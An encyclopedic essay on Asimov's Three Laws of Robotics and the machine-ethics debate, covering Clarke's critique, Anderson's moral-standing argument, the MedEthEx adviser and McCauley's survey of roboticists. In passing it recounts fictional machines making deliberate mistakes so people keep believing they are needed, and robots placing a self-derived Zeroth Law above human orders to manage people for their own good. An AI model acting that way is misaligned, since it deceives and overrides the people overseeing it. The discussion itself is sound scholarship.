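# Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in machine ethics

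## The Three Laws before machine ethics, 1942 to 2005

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer and biochemist Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave to the robots in his science fiction. Under them, a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of importance. Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines that take ethical considerations into account in their own choices, became a research field only in 2005. Writers in the field have argued since then about whether the Laws, which most of their readers already knew, offer a way to make such machines. Much of that argument depends on how the Laws work in the stories, which people who quote them often leave out.

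### The rules and where they came from

The full set first appeared in print in a short story about two engineers stranded on Mercury. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, has one of the engineers count them off on his gloved fingers:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not let anyone come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must do what people tell it to do, unless that would break the First Law.
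3. A robot must keep itself from being destroyed, unless that would break either of the other two laws.

Asimov worked out the Three Laws in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell, largely because he was bored with stories in which a robot turns on its maker. This was a stock plot of science fiction when he was growing up, in the tradition of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), where mass-produced artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity. The Australian computing consultant Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes Asimov's recollection that he "quickly grew tired of this dull hundred-times-told tale". Asimov thought that knowledge had its dangers, but that retreating from it was the wrong response. His own robots would be "machines designed by engineers", with safeguards built into their "positronic" brains.

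Asimov also acknowledged that a perfectly safe robot makes for a poor story, and he was relieved to find enough ambiguity in the 61 words of the Laws to keep supplying him with plots. So from the start, he needed the Laws to sound like a sensible safety specification and still go wrong in interesting ways.

Asimov added a fourth rule in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), in which a robot works out the rule for itself. This Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three, states that a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. Each lower law gains an exception, so a robot may injure one person if sparing that person would violate the Zeroth Law. The University of Michigan's *Beyond Asimov* finds the idea foreshadowed in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which the machines that run the world economy interpret the First Law as protecting humanity as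 a whole.

### A robot going in circles

In "Runaround", Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan have come to Mercury to report on reopening an abandoned mine. The photo-cell banks that shield their station from the sun are failing, and repairing them takes a kilogram of selenium. Donovan sends their one modern robot, SPD 13 or "Speedy", to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not returned, and radio fixes show that it has circled the pool four times in two hours. The men's suits can withstand direct sunlight for only about twenty minutes, so they ride through the mine tunnels on two big, slow robots left by an earlier expedition. When they get close enough to call, Speedy babbles Gilbert and Sullivan at them and runs off.

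Powell works out what has happened from the following facts:

- Donovan gave the order casually. He said that they needed some selenium and where to get it, with no hint of urgency, so the Second Law pull toward the pool was weak.
- Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", and its manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in that model. Its drive to avoid danger was unusually high.
- Carbon monoxide seeps from the ground near the pool. The gas attacks iron, of which Speedy is largely made, and the danger grows as the robot gets nearer.

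Each law sets up what Powell calls a "potential" in the robot's brain. Call the strength of the order *O*, which stays the same wherever the robot is, and the strength of the danger signal *D(r)*, which rises as the distance *r* from the pool falls. Speedy advances while *O* exceeds *D(r)* and backs away while *D(r)* exceeds *O*. It settles at the distance where the two are equal, and the points at that distance form a circle. (This explains why Speedy comes no nearer and goes no farther. Why it keeps running instead of standing still, Powell never quite explains, beyond comparing its state to drunkenness.)

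The engineers cannot raise *O*, because Speedy no longer takes in orders, so Donovan suggests raising *D* instead. They throw jars of oxalic acid behind the robot, where the heat breaks the acid down and releases more carbon monoxide. Speedy retreats from the gas toward the men, but goes back once it disperses. Powell realizes that no amount of acid would do more than move the point of balance.

Powell then relies on the First Law. He walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back unaided, and tells Speedy that he will die without help. The old robot he rode out on was built never to move without a rider, but it sets off to rescue him and ignores his order to stay away. Speedy hesitates, then finally recovers and carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in forty-two minutes.

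### Strict priority and weighing

Taken as written, the Laws have strict priority, so no gain under a lower law can outweigh any loss under a higher one. The plot of "Runaround" depends on the robot not following that priority. Donovan's order did not conflict with the First Law, so it should have overridden the robot's self-protection, however casually he gave it and however expensive the robot was. A robot with strict priorities would have walked into the gas, even if it might dissolve on the way, rather than circling as the robot in the story does.

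Speedy instead weighs a strong claim under a lower law against a weak claim under a higher one, and the two happen to balance. In this story only the First Law looks absolute. Powell insists that the other two "can't stand against it", though he is plainly unsure that this will hold for a robot in Speedy's condition. In other stories even the First Law can vary in strength. In "Escape!", as the University of Michigan page recounts, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin weakens it enough for a machine to design a spaceship whose pilots will die, though only temporarily. Clarke collects passages from the later novels in which the Third Law is stronger relative to the Second on some planets than on others, and in which harm by action outweighs harm by inaction "in general".

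The two readings fail in different ways, so an objection to one may not apply to the other. Under strict priority, the First Law could override the other two almost all the time, since almost anything a robot does carries some small risk to somebody. A stranger could also order an expensive robot to dismantle itself, and it would have to comply unless that harmed a person. Weighing the Laws against each other avoids both results, but the robot's behavior then depends on the strength given to each Law, which the text of the Laws doesn't specify. In "Runaround," the manufacturer chose those strengths to protect an expensive robot, and the choice nearly killed two of its employees.

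### Clarke's study

Many engineers read these stories. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his interest in robots to Asimov and later asked him for a foreword to a robotics manual. Asimov expected real robots to be built with the Laws. The first long technical analysis came only after Asimov's death, when Clarke published it in two parts in *IEEE Computer*, a magazine for computing professionals, in December 1993 and January 1994. He treated the fiction as a thought experiment about a design and asked whether it would work.

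Much of the trouble he finds lies in the wording. In one story, an engineer tells a robot to pull a control bar toward itself "firmly", and the robot, which is far stronger than a person, bends the bar and wrecks the mechanism. "Harm" is a worse problem, as in "Liar!", where a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm and so tells people whatever they want to hear. "Human being" may be the worst, because whoever programs the definition decides whom the First Law protects. In a 1974 story, Asimov's robots exploit this by agreeing to disregard bodily form when judging who is human, and one concludes that its robot companion is the human most fit to give it orders.

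The laws can also conflict. "Runaround" shows a conflict between two laws, which strict priority would resolve. Strict priority does not help with conflicts within a single law, as when two people face equal danger and the robot can save only one, or when two people give contradictory orders. In the later novels, a robot in this position can seize up, a condition Asimov named "roblock". Clarke proposes that the robot detect the tie and choose arbitrarily. That would work, but the robot would then be making life-and-death choices at random. Clarke also notes that the First Law does not cover even the simple case of one terrorist who threatens many lives. Asimov's robots mostly save the larger number of people in such cases, which the law's wording does not authorise.

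A robot also cannot avoid harm that it does not know about. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a murderer has one robot put a chemical in a glass of milk and another serve it, and neither knows that it is helping to poison someone. A character in the novel complains that the First Law leaves out the words "to its knowledge". The same is true in "Runaround", although Powell does not say so. Donovan never told Speedy that two lives depended on the selenium. If he had, the First Law would have supported the errand from the beginning.

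One of Clarke's examples shows how much depends on the exact wording of the laws. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep dragging workers out of radiation that is harmless for short periods, so officials obtain robots with only the first half of the First Law, the ban on injuring humans. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person without breaking the ban, because it would know it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the robot would be free to let it hit the person.

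The Zeroth Law adds to these problems because harm to one person is often visible, but harm to humanity has to be estimated from vague groups and long chains of events. A roboticist in *Robots and Empire* asks how anyone could point to humanity or see an injury to it. Robots that trust their own estimates have a reason to manage people for their own good. In "The Evitable Conflict", the machines already make deliberate mistakes so that people will keep believing they are needed.

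Clarke next asks what rules the robots in the stories must really be following, since the published ones do not account for their behaviour. He arrives at several more:

- a "Meta-Law", under which a robot may not act at all unless its actions are subject to the Laws;
- a duty to obey robots of higher rank, below the duty to obey humans;
- a duty to protect those higher-ranking robots, above the duty of self-protection;
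- a duty to perform the tasks it was programmed for, where no higher law forbids them;
- a "Procreation Law", which bars a robot from helping to design or build any robot that is not subject to the Laws.

He does not offer this as a solution. Even the longer list would not always produce acceptable behaviour, and it loses the simplicity that made the original attractive. He expects that a serious attempt to write such laws would be a political process and would probably end in "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

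Clarke concludes for engineers that, taken together, Asimov's stories disprove the idea that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots. This is probably too strong. Asimov chose his situations because the Laws failed in them, so the stories cannot show how often a rule would fail in ordinary use, or that no better rule exists. They do provide counterexamples, which even as fiction are enough to show that these particular rules are not sufficient. Several of the defects, especially missing knowledge, would also affect a machine without rules. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, puts Clarke's finding more mildly in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007), writing that an engineer might well conclude from it that rules are not an effective way to design a robot that must behave morally.

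Clarke thought the Laws could still serve as guidelines for the people who design, test and maintain machines. He liked that the Laws protect every human equally, while ordinary software serves its owner. Used this way, the Laws make ethics the responsibility of the profession rather than the robot. Researchers in machine ethics began by asking whether that is enough.

### Machine ethics as a field

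The phrase "machine ethics" goes back to 1987, when the journalist Mitchell Waldrop used it in *AI Magazine*. He argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think explicitly about what those values are. He suggested that they might need a theory and practice of machine ethics "in the spirit of Asimov's three laws". He thought a program might hold ethical concepts as a hierarchy of goals, which is close to the form of the Laws, but that it would be hard to say precisely what the concepts ought to be.

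Researchers first met to discuss building such machines in the fall of 2005, at a symposium of AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The contents list from AAAI (2005) includes papers on a mobile robot based on utilitarianism and on what statistics could do for ethics. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, single out a program that learned to apply duties about informed consent, a scheme for mechanising the logic of obligation, a neural network that evaluated ethical decisions, and a tool for analysing rules through cases. Bill Hibbard, whose own paper the reviewers had rejected, complained in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that every paper on implementation but one relied on logic and that none considered reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. The statistics paper suggests he exaggerated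 somewhat, but the early field did lean toward stated principles.

In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson, who helped found the field, distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them. People who use machines are responsible for preventing their misuse, whereas in machine ethics the machine has principles, or a procedure for finding them, and makes the decision itself. A similar distinction separates a designer who follows ethical rules from a machine that reasons with them. For example, a designer may build a train whose doors cannot open while it is moving. The train behaves well, but it contains no representation of the reason for keeping the doors closed and could not apply that reason to a new case.

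Allen and colleagues doubt that careful designers will be enough. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, different companies build its parts, and often nobody can predict how the whole machine will behave in a new situation. An autonomous system that does harm in ignorance is no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but this is little comfort to the people it harms. To minimise harm, such a system has to recognise possible harms and choose accordingly. Allen and colleagues ask whether a household robot should rush to a stranger's aid when this delays its owner's chores, and whether the owner should be able to set the answer. A strict reading of the First Law would always put the stranger first and leave the owner no choice.

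Wallach calls the two sides of this difference operational morality and functional morality. Operational morality is moral behaviour that the designers have fixed in advance. It suits simple systems in limited settings, where designers can foresee every option the machine will meet, and it leaves them in control of the machine's actions and responsible for them. Functional morality is a machine's own capacity to assess and respond to moral considerations. Wallach expects machines to need it once their autonomy takes them beyond what designers can foresee. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious. A machine or program that is sensitive to moral considerations when it acts is an artificial moral agent, a phrase that Allen and two other colleagues had coined in 2000.

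Asimov's robots include examples of both operational and functional morality. Speedy has operational morality but is outside the conditions it was designed for, because nobody at the factory that set the strengths of its laws had considered a casual order and a gas leak together. The robots of *Robots and Empire* have something much closer to functional morality, since they examine the First Law, find it inadequate and put another law above it. Whether a machine with that capacity should be subject to the Three Laws at all is more a moral question than an engineering one. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson took it up at the 2005 symposium, using Asimov's own novella "The Bicentennial Man" as evidence against him.

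## Susan Leigh Anderson's moral case against the Laws, 2005 to 2011

In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, her paper for the 2005 symposium, Anderson argued that the Laws are a bad basis for machine ethics whatever the machine is like. She was replying to people who, on hearing about the field, often say that Asimov has already written the rules for how machines should behave. Her argument depends on moral standing, the status of a being whose interests others must count for their own sake. The Laws make a robot a slave if it has moral standing, and they let people abuse it if it has none. Anderson thinks that people who abuse robots are more likely to mistreat each other.

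The paper also raised questions about machine ethics itself, which she calls machine metaethics, such as what its goal is and whether a computer could work out what is right. The journal *AI and Society* published a version online as Anderson's *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007) and in print in April 2008. This version reaches the same conclusions, but in new notes she concedes some points to critics. In the 2011 book *Machine Ethics*, which Anderson and Anderson edited, she gave machine metaethics one chapter and the Laws another, under the blunter title *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011).

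Others had similar objections. Anderson and Anderson's *Introduction* (2011) to one part of that book reports that the computer scientist James Gips, in an early article on ethical robots, dismissed the Laws as too slavish because he wanted robots that could behave as people's equals. The philosopher Aaron Sloman also called the Laws unethical. Susan Leigh Anderson's argument is the most fully worked out, and she based it on one of Asimov's stories.

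### Andrew and the bullies

Asimov wrote "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) for a volume marking the bicentennial of the United States. He told Anderson that the volume never appeared. The story's hero, Andrew, is an experimental robot who works as a servant for the Martin family and has the Three Laws built into him. The youngest daughter, Little Miss, names him. After he carves her a wooden pendant, the family discovers his gift for woodwork and encourages it. With Little Miss's help, Andrew wins the right to earn money from his work and then sues for his freedom. The opposing lawyer argues that only a human being can be free. The judge rules that nobody may deny freedom to an object with a mind advanced enough to understand and want it.

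The ruling changes Andrew's legal position but leaves the Laws in his brain. Soon after he starts wearing clothes, he meets some bullies on his way to the library. They order him to undress, then decide to make him take himself apart. The Second Law outranks the Third, so he has to obey. He cannot fight them off because he might hurt them, which the First Law forbids. Little Miss's son arrives just in time, but the court's decision does not protect Andrew, because any passer-by can still order him to destroy himself.

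Andrew later moves his brain into a humanlike body, then arranges for the brain to fail slowly, as a human brain does. He argues that this does not break the Third Law, because losing his aspirations would be a worse death than losing his body. People accept him as a man only after this, and he dies two hundred years after he was made.

Anderson reads the story as Asimov's rejection of his own Laws. This reading is probably too strong, because Asimov also defended the Laws in essays, and the conversation she reports was about how he came to write the story. But her argument depends only on the bullies scene and a reason to think that what happens there is wrong, whether or not Asimov agreed with her.

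### If the robot has moral standing

Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing. Anderson asks whether Andrew meets each of the best-known criteria, without deciding which is correct.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, and the contemporary utilitarian Peter Singer base moral standing on sentience, the capacity to suffer or feel pleasure. Andrew tells his owner that woodwork makes the circuits of his brain "somehow flow more easily", and that this matches the way people use the word "enjoy". He quivers when he realises that he cannot protect himself from the bullies. Anderson admits that Asimov has to stretch a little to present Andrew as sentient.

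Immanuel Kant required self-consciousness. Andrew seems to have it when he asks a robot surgeon for an operation that will damage him. The surgeon objects that it may not inflict damage, and Andrew replies that the rule protects humans and that he is a robot too. In a note to the journal version, Anderson reports the philosopher Christopher Grau's objection that Kant probably meant something more demanding, including autonomy and an ability to recognise the moral law. She answers that this stricter test would also exclude very young children.

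Michael Tooley held that a being has a right only if it can have the interest that the right serves, so it has a right to freedom only if it can want freedom. Andrew tells the court that he wants freedom, and the judge decides the case on almost exactly this ground.

Tibor Machan reserved rights for moral agents, beings that others can expect to behave morally. Anderson thinks this requirement is too strict, because small children have rights but no duties, yet she still applies it to Andrew. To hold him responsible, we would have to believe that he meant to act as he did and could have acted otherwise, and his inventive reading of the Third Law suggests both. A robot that follows moral principles only because of its programming would not meet the requirement.

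Mary Anne Warren listed six marks of a person: sentience, emotionality, reason, communication, self-awareness and moral agency. Andrew is weak only on emotionality, showing little feeling before his last words, "Little Miss". Anderson gives this mark less weight than Warren does because in the story human emotion, mostly fear of robots, leads people to treat Andrew badly.

If Andrew does have moral standing, the Laws are hard to defend as rules for him. Under strict priority, a stranger's whim counts for more than Andrew's existence, and his wish for freedom does not count at all. Any theory that gives his interests some weight would have to reject that ranking. The objection has less force against the graded Laws of "Runaround". Andrew's story has a trace of that grading too, since Asimov writes that Andrew could not resist if the bullies gave the order forcefully enough. A lazily worded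 order might have failed, but that is still poor protection for someone with a right to life.

Anderson's argument is weakest when it moves from Andrew to a real machine. Asimov can write that Andrew felt something, but an engineer can judge only by the machine's behaviour. In the story, Little Miss answers this by telling her father that she doesn't know what he feels inside either, and that if Andrew reacts to ideas as people do, nobody can ask for more. But we have other reasons to think that people feel what we feel, because they have bodies like ours and were born as we were. A program that only recombined things people had written could also tell a judge that it wished to be free. Anderson acknowledges that nearly every criterion would be hard to establish in a real robot.

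Tooley's criterion creates another problem for Anderson, because a robot that could not want freedom would have no right to it. A manufacturer could then avoid the charge of slavery by building robots that are unable to want freedom. Something like this happens in "The Bicentennial Man," where the robots made after Andrew are predictable. The criteria Anderson surveys don't settle whether it would be wrong to design a mind that never objects to serving.

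This half of Anderson's argument against the Laws therefore applies to a kind of machine that nobody has shown to exist. She seems to accept that. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) includes an interview in which she says that people need not worry about respecting machines' autonomy until the machines show the qualities of full ethical agents. Until then, she thinks it perfectly appropriate to design them to serve people.

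### If it has none

Anderson draws on Kant's writing about animals to discuss machines without moral standing. Kant thought that animals exist to serve human ends and that our duties concerning them are indirect duties, which we owe to other people. He condemned cruelty to animals because a person who is cruel to them "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". In his example, a master ought to keep a faithful dog when it grows too old to work, because this helps to sustain the habits he needs for dealing with human servants.

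Anderson applies this to the bullies. Even if Andrew feels nothing and has no rights, the bullies are practising cruelty on something that looks and acts like a person, and the Laws make this easy because they leave him unable to refuse. They also insult Andrew's rescuer when he arrives, calling him "pudgy". Anderson takes this as the spread of cruelty to humans that Kant feared, and concludes that Kant would have condemned the Laws.

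The scene is weak evidence that mistreating robots leads people to mistreat humans. The bullies were presumably bullies before they met Andrew, and people who are cruel by temperament will be cruel to both robots and humans without either habit causing the other. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to mistreat a humanlike robot or use it normally, then measure how each group treated another person. Anderson cites no experiments. She supports the causal claim with Kant's observation about animals and Asimov's fictional scene.

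Even if cruelty does spread, Kant's reasoning depends on resemblance, since the old dog matters because its service is like human service. Anderson acknowledges this and infers that the argument grows stronger as machines become more like people in appearance or function. By the same logic, it weakens for machines that don't resemble people. Kicking a robot arm that welds car doors is perhaps no worse for a person's character than kicking a vending machine. She replies that AI researchers aim to reproduce intelligent human behaviour, so the machines that most need ethics will probably resemble us to a significant degree. Her reply is plausible for robots that talk but much less so for robots that sort parcels.

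Kant's duty also falls on the dog's master, and preventing cruelty to dogs means restricting people rather than training dogs to disobey. Similarly, a law against abusing humanlike robots would address Anderson's worry directly without changing the Three Laws. She partly concedes this in a note to the journal version, which grants that the Laws strictly place no permissions or obligations on humans. She adds that, without other principles about how people should treat robots, it is natural to read the Laws as permitting abuse. But this is a reason to supply those principles.

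Changing the robot has one practical advantage. No police officer was on the road to the library, but a robot that could refuse to dismantle itself would have stopped the abuse immediately. An exception to the Second Law for pointless orders to self-destruct would allow this refusal, and owners would want one anyway to protect their property. Kant would not require much more, since Anderson notes that on his view we may make such machines serve our ends as long as we do not mistreat them. Her second case therefore supports amending the Laws, but falls well short of showing that robots without moral standing should not have to obey.

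### An adviser first

Partly because of her doubts about moral standing, Anderson recommends building a program that advises people before building machines that act on their own principles.

Some of her reasons are practical. An adviser can begin with one profession and one kind of decision. It can ask its user for facts that a robot would have to find out for itself, and leave the user to decide cases on which ethicists disagree. The public will probably accept an adviser more easily because people still make the decisions. She also expects a machine to apply a principle more consistently than people, who often get carried away by emotion.

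Her main reason is that a machine that advises on dealings between humans does not need to know whether it counts morally itself, whereas a robot that acts on its own does. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy that can illustrate this. Jeremy applies the utilitarian rule that the right action produces the most net pleasure. It scores each person's pleasure from −2 to 2, multiplies the score by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and adds up the results.

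Suppose that one bully would very likely get mild pleasure from seeing Andrew dismantled, which scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and that Andrew would very likely suffer badly, which scores −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. Leaving him alone scores 0. If Andrew counts, dismantling him totals −0.8, and the program recommends leaving him alone. If he doesn't count, the total is +0.8, and the program recommends dismantling him.

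With three bullies, the total is +0.8 even when Andrew counts (2.4 − 1.6). Jeremy's coarse scale exaggerates the effect, but results like this lead most ethicists to reject simple utilitarianism, which can sacrifice an individual's rights to the pleasure of a group. Anderson and colleagues moved on to a theory with several duties.

### Duties without a fixed order

Anderson and colleagues took the theory from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed seven prima facie duties: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. A prima facie duty binds unless a stronger duty conflicts with it. Ross gave no method beyond intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case. Anderson and colleagues object that this lets people justify whatever they already wanted to do.

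Their remedy was to learn the method from expert judgments. MedEthEx, their medical adviser, handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three duties involved are preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

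Two of the program's training cases show how the scores work. One patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Another, who has incurable cancer, refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he no longer has cancer.

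| Patient and option | Preventing harm | Improving life | Autonomy | Experts' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic: accept refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 | Yes |
| Antibiotic: try again | +2 | +2 | −1 | |
| Chemotherapy: accept refusal | −1 | −1 | +1 | |
| Chemotherapy: try again | +1 | +1 | −1 | Yes |

The experts accept the first patient's decision because it is fully his own, even though he will probably die. They would try again with the second patient, who has less to lose, because he is deciding on a false belief.

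No fixed ranking of the three duties gives both answers. If preventing harm or improving the patient's life came first, the health worker would have to try again to persuade the man who refuses the antibiotic. If autonomy came first, the worker would have to accept the cancer patient's refusal. Giving the duties fixed weights does not work either. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting the refusal shows that the antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *b*), while the chemotherapy case requires *a* < *h* + *b*. These cannot both be true. Anderson and colleagues say that simple weights cannot express how the duties are related, and this contradiction proves it for their scores.

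They used inductive logic programming instead, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules. They gave the program four cases with the right answers, and the same four with the answers reversed as examples of mistakes. It looked for conditions that fitted every right answer and none of the wrong ones. Under the principle it found, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a great improvement in quality of life. The principle also covers the other 14 of the dilemma's 18 possible cases.

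Under the Three Laws, the religious patient's refusal would count as an order under the Second Law, but the First Law would override it because he will come to harm without treatment. The robot would have to keep pressing him to accept treatment, and it might treat him by force if it judged that to be the lesser harm. MedEthEx instead recommends accepting his decision, and its options never include forced treatment.

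MedEthEx differs from a fixed order less than it seems to. In half of the 18 cases the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and the learned principle accepts the refusal in all of them, even when the patient will die. Within this dilemma, a fully autonomous refusal is as absolute as the First Law. But in MedEthEx the priority depends on the circumstances, and the programmers can revise the principle if experts judge a new case differently. One could write the same principle as an ordered list of rules with conditions attached, which suggests that the trouble with Asimov's Laws lies more in their lack of such conditions than in their having an order.

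The success is also small, because the right answers came from a textbook on medical decisions and the team's own ethicist, and the program can learn only where experts agree. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) go further and say that machines should not decide for themselves where ethicists disagree. Ethicists disagree about whether a robot has moral standing, so the method cannot yet answer that question, on which Anderson's own case against the Laws depends. Other researchers have kept the idea of an adviser. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich describe an algorithm that advises on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions.

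By 2010 the Andersons had moved from systems that give advice to one that acts, putting the learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao reminds a patient to take a medication and emails an overseer, usually a doctor, if the patient keeps refusing. The doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much benefit could be lost, and how soon each could happen. As the hours pass, the robot recalculates how far each duty is satisfied or violated. It reminds the patient once the principle favours reminding over staying quiet, and alerts the doctor only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

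In the 2021 interview, Anderson called the fixed hierarchy the most significant problem with the Laws, ranking it above the abuse that had been central to her case in 2005. Michael Anderson added that a robot has a duty to maintain itself, which should sometimes but not always take priority. *Robot Be Good* describes an imaginary care-home robot that works this way. It fetches drinks and carries messages all morning, then returns to its charger when its battery is low and the residents are absorbed in a television show. Under a strict reading of the Three Laws, any resident who wanted another drink could keep the robot working until its battery ran out.

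## Whether engineers could build the Laws, and who should bear the duty, 2007 to 2009

In 2007 Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, asked whether anyone could actually build a robot that obeys the Three Laws. Clarke had looked for the answer in Asimov's fiction. McCauley wrote to people who worked on real robots and reported their mostly doubtful opinions in "AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics". He proposed that roboticists hold themselves to an oath instead. In 2009 Robin Murphy and David Woods rewrote the Laws themselves in "Beyond Asimov", so that the first one binds the people who deploy a robot.

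### Fear of robots

McCauley thought public fear would be the biggest obstacle for intelligent robots. Asimov called it the "Frankenstein complex", the fear people feel when technology enters territory they regard as God's. McCauley saw the Laws as Asimov's attempt to calm this fear. He considered it unfounded and complained that several people had made names for themselves partly by encouraging it, but he still wanted laboratories to take it into account, especially those building fully autonomous humanoids.

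People may fear that robots will rise against us, or only that they will hurt somebody by accident. In his paper, McCauley argued against the first fear, and so did Aaron Sloman, one of the researchers who answered his emails. Sloman wrote that people already treat each other about as badly as any machine is likely to treat them, and that much of this cruelty comes from religious intolerance, nationalism, greed or sadism. He thought that more intelligent machines would be less likely to behave in these ways, but this step is weak because he gave no reason why intelligence should bring better goals. His argument also covers only malice, and Speedy nearly killed two men in "Runaround" without any malice.

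Computer scientists worried about accidents well before McCauley wrote. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers had a credible way to make them safe. They asked how an agent should act when its goals conflict with avoiding harm, and when it should stop a person from harming herself. Showing that robots will not rebel leaves these questions open, and on their view the public has reason to worry until someone answers them.

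### Safety features for a tool

McCauley had read Asimov since high school, and Asimov's essays interested him in the question. In University of Memphis' *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, he recounts learning from the essays that Asimov fully expected real robots to be built with the Laws. Asimov expected this because he saw the Laws as a plain statement of the safety measures people build into any tool, not because he had invented them. In a 1968 passage that Aberystwyth University reproduces, he points out that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, and asks the reader to consider a robot "as simply another artifact".

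Anderson, by contrast, reads "The Bicentennial Man" as Asimov's rejection of the Laws. Asimov probably didn't just change his mind, since the essays on robots that McCauley cites came out after the story, in 1978 and in a 1990 collection. But both claims can be largely true if they concern different robots. Safeguards do no wrong to the robot in the 1968 passage, which is an artifact, but they leave Andrew defenceless even after he has won his freedom. Asimov could consistently want the Laws in the first robot and regret them in the second, but he never supplied a rule for telling when a robot has stopped being a tool.

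The comparison with tools also makes the Laws look easier to build than they are. A knife's hilt protects the hand without having to detect it, but the second half of the First Law roughly requires a robot to rescue bystanders, which nobody expects of a knife. The hilt is an example of what Wallach calls operational morality, because the designer has made all the decisions in advance, while a robot that followed the Laws as written would have to make many decisions itself.

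### Five emails

McCauley emailed a handful of researchers he had met or whose papers he knew. Almost all of them replied, and he published five of the answers with permission. He called the responses unscientific. They can't show what roboticists in general believed, so their value is in the reasons the researchers gave. His email described the Laws as Asimov did, built in at such a low level that the robot could not break them, and asked how feasible it might be to implement them in future intelligent robots.

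Doug Blank, a computer scientist at Bryn Mawr College, wrote that most robots could not recognize a human by sight, and that this was the easiest concept the Laws required. A robot would also need to understand harm, intentions and itself. The hard part, he wrote, was for the robot to predict what would happen if it acted and decide whether that would break a rule.

David Bourne of Carnegie Mellon University thought that prediction could never be complete. He considered it "unknowable", in absolute terms, whether an instruction will crash a program or drive a robot through a person. A robot can look before it moves its arm, but it may fail to see the danger. Looking is also an action, so the robot would have to check its possible consequences too, and then those of the check, without end. Bourne still wanted the robot to look. His objection means that the First Law can't guarantee that no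 person will come to harm, but a robot could still have a weaker duty to take reasonable care. People can't fully predict the consequences of their actions either, and we usually still think they have a duty to avoid hurting each other.

Even a robot with perfect foresight would need to know what counts as harm. James Kuffner, also at Carnegie Mellon, asked how to encode "come to harm" in a digital computer, which deals only with logical or numerical problems. Sloman thought the difficulty lay in the idea of harm itself. A parent who forcibly restrains a child about to do something dangerous is behaving well, but the same act by a stranger might count as harm. An action can also benefit one person and hurt another, or hurt someone now and benefit them later, and the Laws give no rule for choosing. People would have to agree on how to settle these cases before engineers could program a robot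 to do so.

Even if they did agree, it would still be unclear where in the machine to put the rule. Maja Mataric of the University of Southern California explained that the software responsible for a robot's safety is complex and distributed, and does not break down easily into a hierarchy of rules. She added that no robotics textbook took the Laws seriously enough to include them, although their general goals are a priority for every robot that works with people. Blank expected the problem to get worse as robots improved. The behaviour of a robot clever enough to understand the Laws would probably come from many lower-level systems acting together. The robot would follow spoken rules about as well as people do, and nobody would know its internal language well enough to wire the rules in. He compared wiring them in to using brain surgery to stop people breaking the law.

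Bourne also disliked ranking obedience above self-protection. People make many mistakes when they program machines, so he thought it reasonable for a robot to check that an order will not damage it. He wrote that most robots refuse commands to move faster or push harder than their design allows, which reverses Asimov's ranking. He saw the Third Law as part of a chain of command like the military's, in which an officer can send a private to his death on the assumption that the officer knows more. Armies make exceptions for commanders in the field because they may know more about local conditions, as the robot in "Runaround" knew about the gas when the humans commanding it did not.

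Only Sloman asked whether anyone should build the Laws into robots. If a robot is as intelligent as we are, has lived as long and has as many friends and dependents, he saw no reason to subject it to different ethical laws, and he called doing so a form of racialism or speciesism. Like Anderson's, this objection applies only to a kind of robot that nobody has shown to exist. He thought designers of other robots had the same responsibilities as designers of nuclear power plants or giant dams.

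### The oath

McCauley concluded from these replies that the Laws were impractical, though researchers were giving much thought to the ethical issues behind them. He wanted roboticists to adopt a standard like the Hippocratic Oath, which would keep the spirit of the Laws and make people responsible for it. Brown University's *Who Will Drive the Revolution?* (2013) quotes a line in which the roboticist promises to remember that intelligent machines "are for the benefit of humanity" and to "strive to contribute to the human race through my creations".

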